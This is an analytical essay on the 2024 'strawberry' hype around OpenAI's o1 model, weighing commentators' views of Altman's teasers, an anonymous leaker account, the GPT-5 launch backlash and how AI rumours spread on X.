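In his Intelligencer column for New York magazine, John Herrman held OpenAI largely responsible. He argued that the company made broad claims that human-level intelligence was close and kept its release plans secret, while employees who had become minor celebrities among AI enthusiasts posted cryptic messages. He wrote that this built anticipation in ways that "materially benefit OpenAI", because increasingly sceptical investors needed to hear that much bigger models were coming. The long wait between big models had also left a "speculative void", which was filling with paranoia, fear "and a little bit of fraud".

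Much of this matches the record. In May OpenAI had announced a new frontier model without giving a name or date, and it would not discuss Strawberry. But Herrman cited no investor whom the hints had persuaded. He also doubted that OpenAI's products would live up to its "oracular messaging", and the evidence on that soon became mixed. OpenAI released o1 while the print issue carrying his column, dated 9–22 September 2024, was still on sale. The model was a real advance in reasoning but fell far short of human-level intelligence.

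A video commentary from mid-August, transcribed in Learning Library's *OpenAI's Hype Over Delivery Dilemma*, argued that OpenAI had to look like the leader in AI so that Microsoft, its main backer, could sell OpenAI's models to large companies. It said hype therefore made sense "from a game theory perspective", even though it frustrated customers still waiting for the voice mode and the Sora video generator that OpenAI had shown months before. Meta was not trying to make money from its Llama models and wanted developers to build on them, so it had more to gain from releasing a model than from teasing one.

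The speaker also thought that OpenAI had leaked Strawberry because developers were switching to Llama and to Anthropic's Claude. The dates don't fit this well, since Reuters had seen the Strawberry document in May, before the Llama release in July, and no one has shown that OpenAI arranged the leak. Despite distrusting the hype, the speaker also wrongly predicted that Strawberry would not be widely available "for a while". Paying ChatGPT users got o1-preview a month later.

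### Fans and a hint at QAnon

Katie Notopoulos focused more on the audience. In Business Insider, she compared people following the strawberry rumours to pop fans who build elaborate stories out of tiny clues, such as those who decided that Beyoncé would perform at the Democratic convention. She joked that AI had reached a new height with its first "online fandom meltdown".

The comparison suits the people who counted the berries in Altman's photo, many of whom were probably having fun. It suits Haynes less well because the account frightened her. Notopoulos described the fans as excited and positive about AI, but the crowd Herrman described also included critics and "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity.

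Notopoulos then described people who believed that pseudonymous accounts were feeding them secrets from inside powerful institutions. They shared codewords, got occasional attention from "the Big Boss himself" and cared about something called Q*. "Does any of this sound familiar?" she asked. She must have meant QAnon, though she did not name it. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that grew from 2017 around anonymous posts by "Q", who claimed to be a government insider.

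The strawberry following did resemble QAnon in form. When the promised GPT-5 did not arrive, Haynes at first looked for some sense in which it had, as believers in failed prophecies often do. But QAnon's followers thought they were exposing a criminal conspiracy, while the strawberry followers were waiting for a product from a company that really was developing one. Many of them also gave up quickly, and Haynes did so within two days of the missed date.

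### Proof of humanity and the Antichrist

The guest author at techUK concluded that people can no longer tell who is human online. The author argued that "proof of human" would matter for public services as well as private conversations, and that public bodies needed strategies to protect services ranging from healthcare to government.

Lily Ashwood is an odd example for this argument, because she was a person whom listeners took for a machine. No AI is known to have fooled anyone in that conversation. Her case illustrates the opposite problem, since once listeners suspected her, nothing she said or did convinced all of them that she was human. A credential that proves someone is human would help a person in that position, so the author's conclusion is better than the argument for it.

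James Poulos warned of a spiritual danger in a Blaze Media article whose headline raised the question of whether the account was the Antichrist. In his reading, the Antichrist imitates Christ and does not resemble the devil. He offers people what they seek from God and then takes God's place. Poulos feared that AI could become a "digital god" that simulates religious ecstasy without the repentance and self-discipline he thinks true spiritual life requires. This is why the account's post about Jesus and universal basic income alarmed him. He replied to the account with a saying about humility by the monk John Climacus but got no response.

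The public record can't confirm or refute a claim about the Antichrist, but Poulos took seriously the religious language in the posts, which other writers treated as merely stylistic. Talk of portals, a coming transformation and "tonight, we evolve" borrows from prophecy, which may be part of why some readers found it so gripping.

### Sceptics on OpenAI's forum

Some OpenAI users were unimpressed before o1 appeared. In a thread titled *Why strawberry is not interesting to me* on the company's forum, one user would not trust information circulating "based on hearsay". Another would have welcomed modest progress, such as a 90% cut in hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but thought the hype made it sound as if the singularity had arrived, and wrote "Show me the money." A third wanted to see something like a new advance in mathematics.

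One participant asked who was supposed to deliver results, given that OpenAI had announced nothing called Strawberry. Another replied that the company was still "supporting the hype wagons with cryptic messages", and that people fed small doses of cryptic information would invent "the most insane crackpot theories". Both had a point, since OpenAI had promised nothing about Strawberry, but its chief executive had encouraged people to think about it.

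When OpenAI released o1 in September, it gave the sceptics much of what they had asked for by publishing test scores and letting paying users try the model. The release did not satisfy the user who wanted new mathematics, because o1's headline score came from exam problems with known answers.

### The case for the photo

No commentator seems to have defended the photo at length. Business Insider, in an earlier article, called it a "lighthearted post", and VentureBeat found it "fairly innocuous" on its own. One user in the forum thread wrote that "anticipation is the greatest joy".

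Teasers are ordinary marketing, and few people think a film studio is dishonest for putting up posters months before a film opens. Altman's photo asserted nothing false, and the Strawberry project it hinted at was real. OpenAI released the model five weeks later, so anyone who took the photo to mean only that Strawberry was coming was right. The false dates and the talk of AGI came from the @iruletheworldmo account, and Altman was not responsible for them.

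This seems a good defence of the photo. It works less well for Altman's friendly joke in reply to the account, which was promising AGI that same week. He knew better than almost anyone that the promise was false.

### Whether Altman meant it as a hint

The coverage contains no explanation from Altman of the photo, so the best evidence is what he did on other occasions. In late April 2024 an unidentified model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena. While people were guessing who had made it, Altman posted "i do have a soft spot for gpt2", according to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024). Days later he posted "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and Quartz reported that a model with that exact name went online the next day. An outsider is unlikely to have guessed that name, so Altman was plainly hinting at something he knew about.

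Altman's strawberry photo fits this habit. Noam Brown confirmed, in a statement Willison quoted, that OpenAI itself called the project Strawberry, so the allusion is very unlikely to have been accidental.

What Altman meant to say about timing is much less clear. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute guessed that the next model was already finished, which looks like a good guess now that o1's date is known. But a similar hint misled people that autumn, when Altman wrote that he was "excited for the winter constellations to rise soon". Many readers connected this with Orion, the reported name of another OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, Altman dismissed a report in The Verge about plans to release Orion, and OpenAI confirmed that the possible successor to GPT-4 would not launch that year. In the forum thread *Orion Announcement .. to be soon in winter?*, one user thought that people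 read too much into Altman's tweets, while another insisted that he "isn't one to make seemingly casual posts without a deeper purpose". Both could be right, since Altman may hint deliberately without giving a reliable date.

### What the reply did for the account

Several commentators thought Altman's reply made the account more believable. Haynes wrote that he "joined in and fueled the fire", and Herrman reported that the account's posts spread beyond their original audience after the reply. Poulos went further and wrote that the account's apparent inside knowledge drew replies from Altman and others. Altman's reply does not support that claim, because it shows only that he had seen the post and chose to answer it.

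Altman's reply very probably made the account seem more credible, whether or not he intended it to. Haynes's testimony is stronger evidence of this than the known follower counts, because she described her own change of mind. The counts are too coarse to separate the effect of the reply from that of the photo.

### Who gained

The account gained most visibly, since its audience went on growing despite the failed predictions.

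OpenAI got press coverage for a garden photo in a week when the other news about the company was that senior people were leaving. That was surely worth something, but nobody has published figures linking the episode to subscriptions or investment. OpenAI's later purchase of TBPN, a live technology show on X, is better evidence that it values this audience. The rumoured price was in the "low hundreds of millions", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026).

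Hype also caused problems for the company. In January 2025, when a rumour spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". Brown, too, objected to "vague AI hype" and stressed that many research problems remained unsolved. Nolan reported that the rumour had grown partly out of teasers by OpenAI's own employees. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman had posted the six-word story "Near the singularity; unclear which side" less than three weeks before his complaint.

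The January rumour also counts against part of Herrman's explanation, because followers speculated even though they had plenty of real news to discuss. OpenAI had announced a series of updates to its reasoning models only the month before, including that it was testing o3.

### The Death Star and "twitter vibes"

Altman continued to post cryptic pictures. The night before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he posted an image of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. This teaser was much easier to interpret than the strawberries. According to 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*, OpenAI had posted a plainer notice of a livestream, and Altman then added that it would last about an hour.

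The GPT-5 launch went badly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recalled that OpenAI had teased the model for months and presented it as a significant step towards AGI. Reddit users complained almost immediately that the company had taken away older models they preferred, especially GPT-4o. One post calling the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes. Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that users had also disliked the new model's colder manner.

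Most of the anger was about losing GPT-4o without warning, not about hype. People who had built their work around the model, or had grown attached to it, would have objected even if Altman had never posted an image of the Death Star. High expectations probably made the disappointment worse, though Platformer's account does not show by how much.

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, including during the strawberry episode. Willison (2025) linked to his essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, on 15 July 2025. As Thubron (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, French-Owen wrote that if a tweet about OpenAI went viral, someone at the company would probably read and consider it. He also quoted a friend's joke that "this company runs on twitter vibes."

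In context, that line is about OpenAI paying attention to X, though people sometimes quote it as if it described a publicity strategy. Staff therefore probably noticed the strawberry account, but the line does not suggest that they planned or helped it. French-Owen's description of a very secretive company supports Herrman's argument better.

### How a rumour travels in 2026

By 2026 this behaviour extended well beyond OpenAI. An Intelligencer column, *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), described an entire industry "addicted to X", where rumours and leaks appear before they spread more widely. Real news often breaks there first too. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns in September 2026, his post on X announcing it drew more than 100 million views. Anyone who wants to follow AI closely therefore has good reason to read employees' posts, even though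 it means reading a lot of nonsense.

In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how a rumour usually spreads. It might start with "leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000 followers that collects AI news, passes it on. A writer, investor or chief executive then adds a theory based on Chubby's post, and soon everyone is speculating. At each step the claim can reach more people while getting further from whoever had the evidence.

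The habits of 2024 were still recognisable. After an OpenAI employee posted about the coding tool Codex, some users turned to numerology to predict the next model's release. "We all need to touch grass man," one person replied. OpenAI was by then releasing new models every couple of months, so people did not need a long wait to start looking for signs. The gap that Herrman described may have made the speculation worse in the summer of 2024, but it can't fully explain it.

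Axios calls leo "reliable", though it gives no count of right and wrong predictions. If Axios is right, an anonymous leaker can be worth following, and anonymity was not the main problem with @iruletheworldmo. Some other accounts offer evidence that does not depend on a hidden source, such as Tibor Blaho's, which shares discoveries made by reverse engineering software (taking it apart to see what it contains). Follower count is a poor guide to accuracy, since the strawberry account has about three times as many followers as leo.
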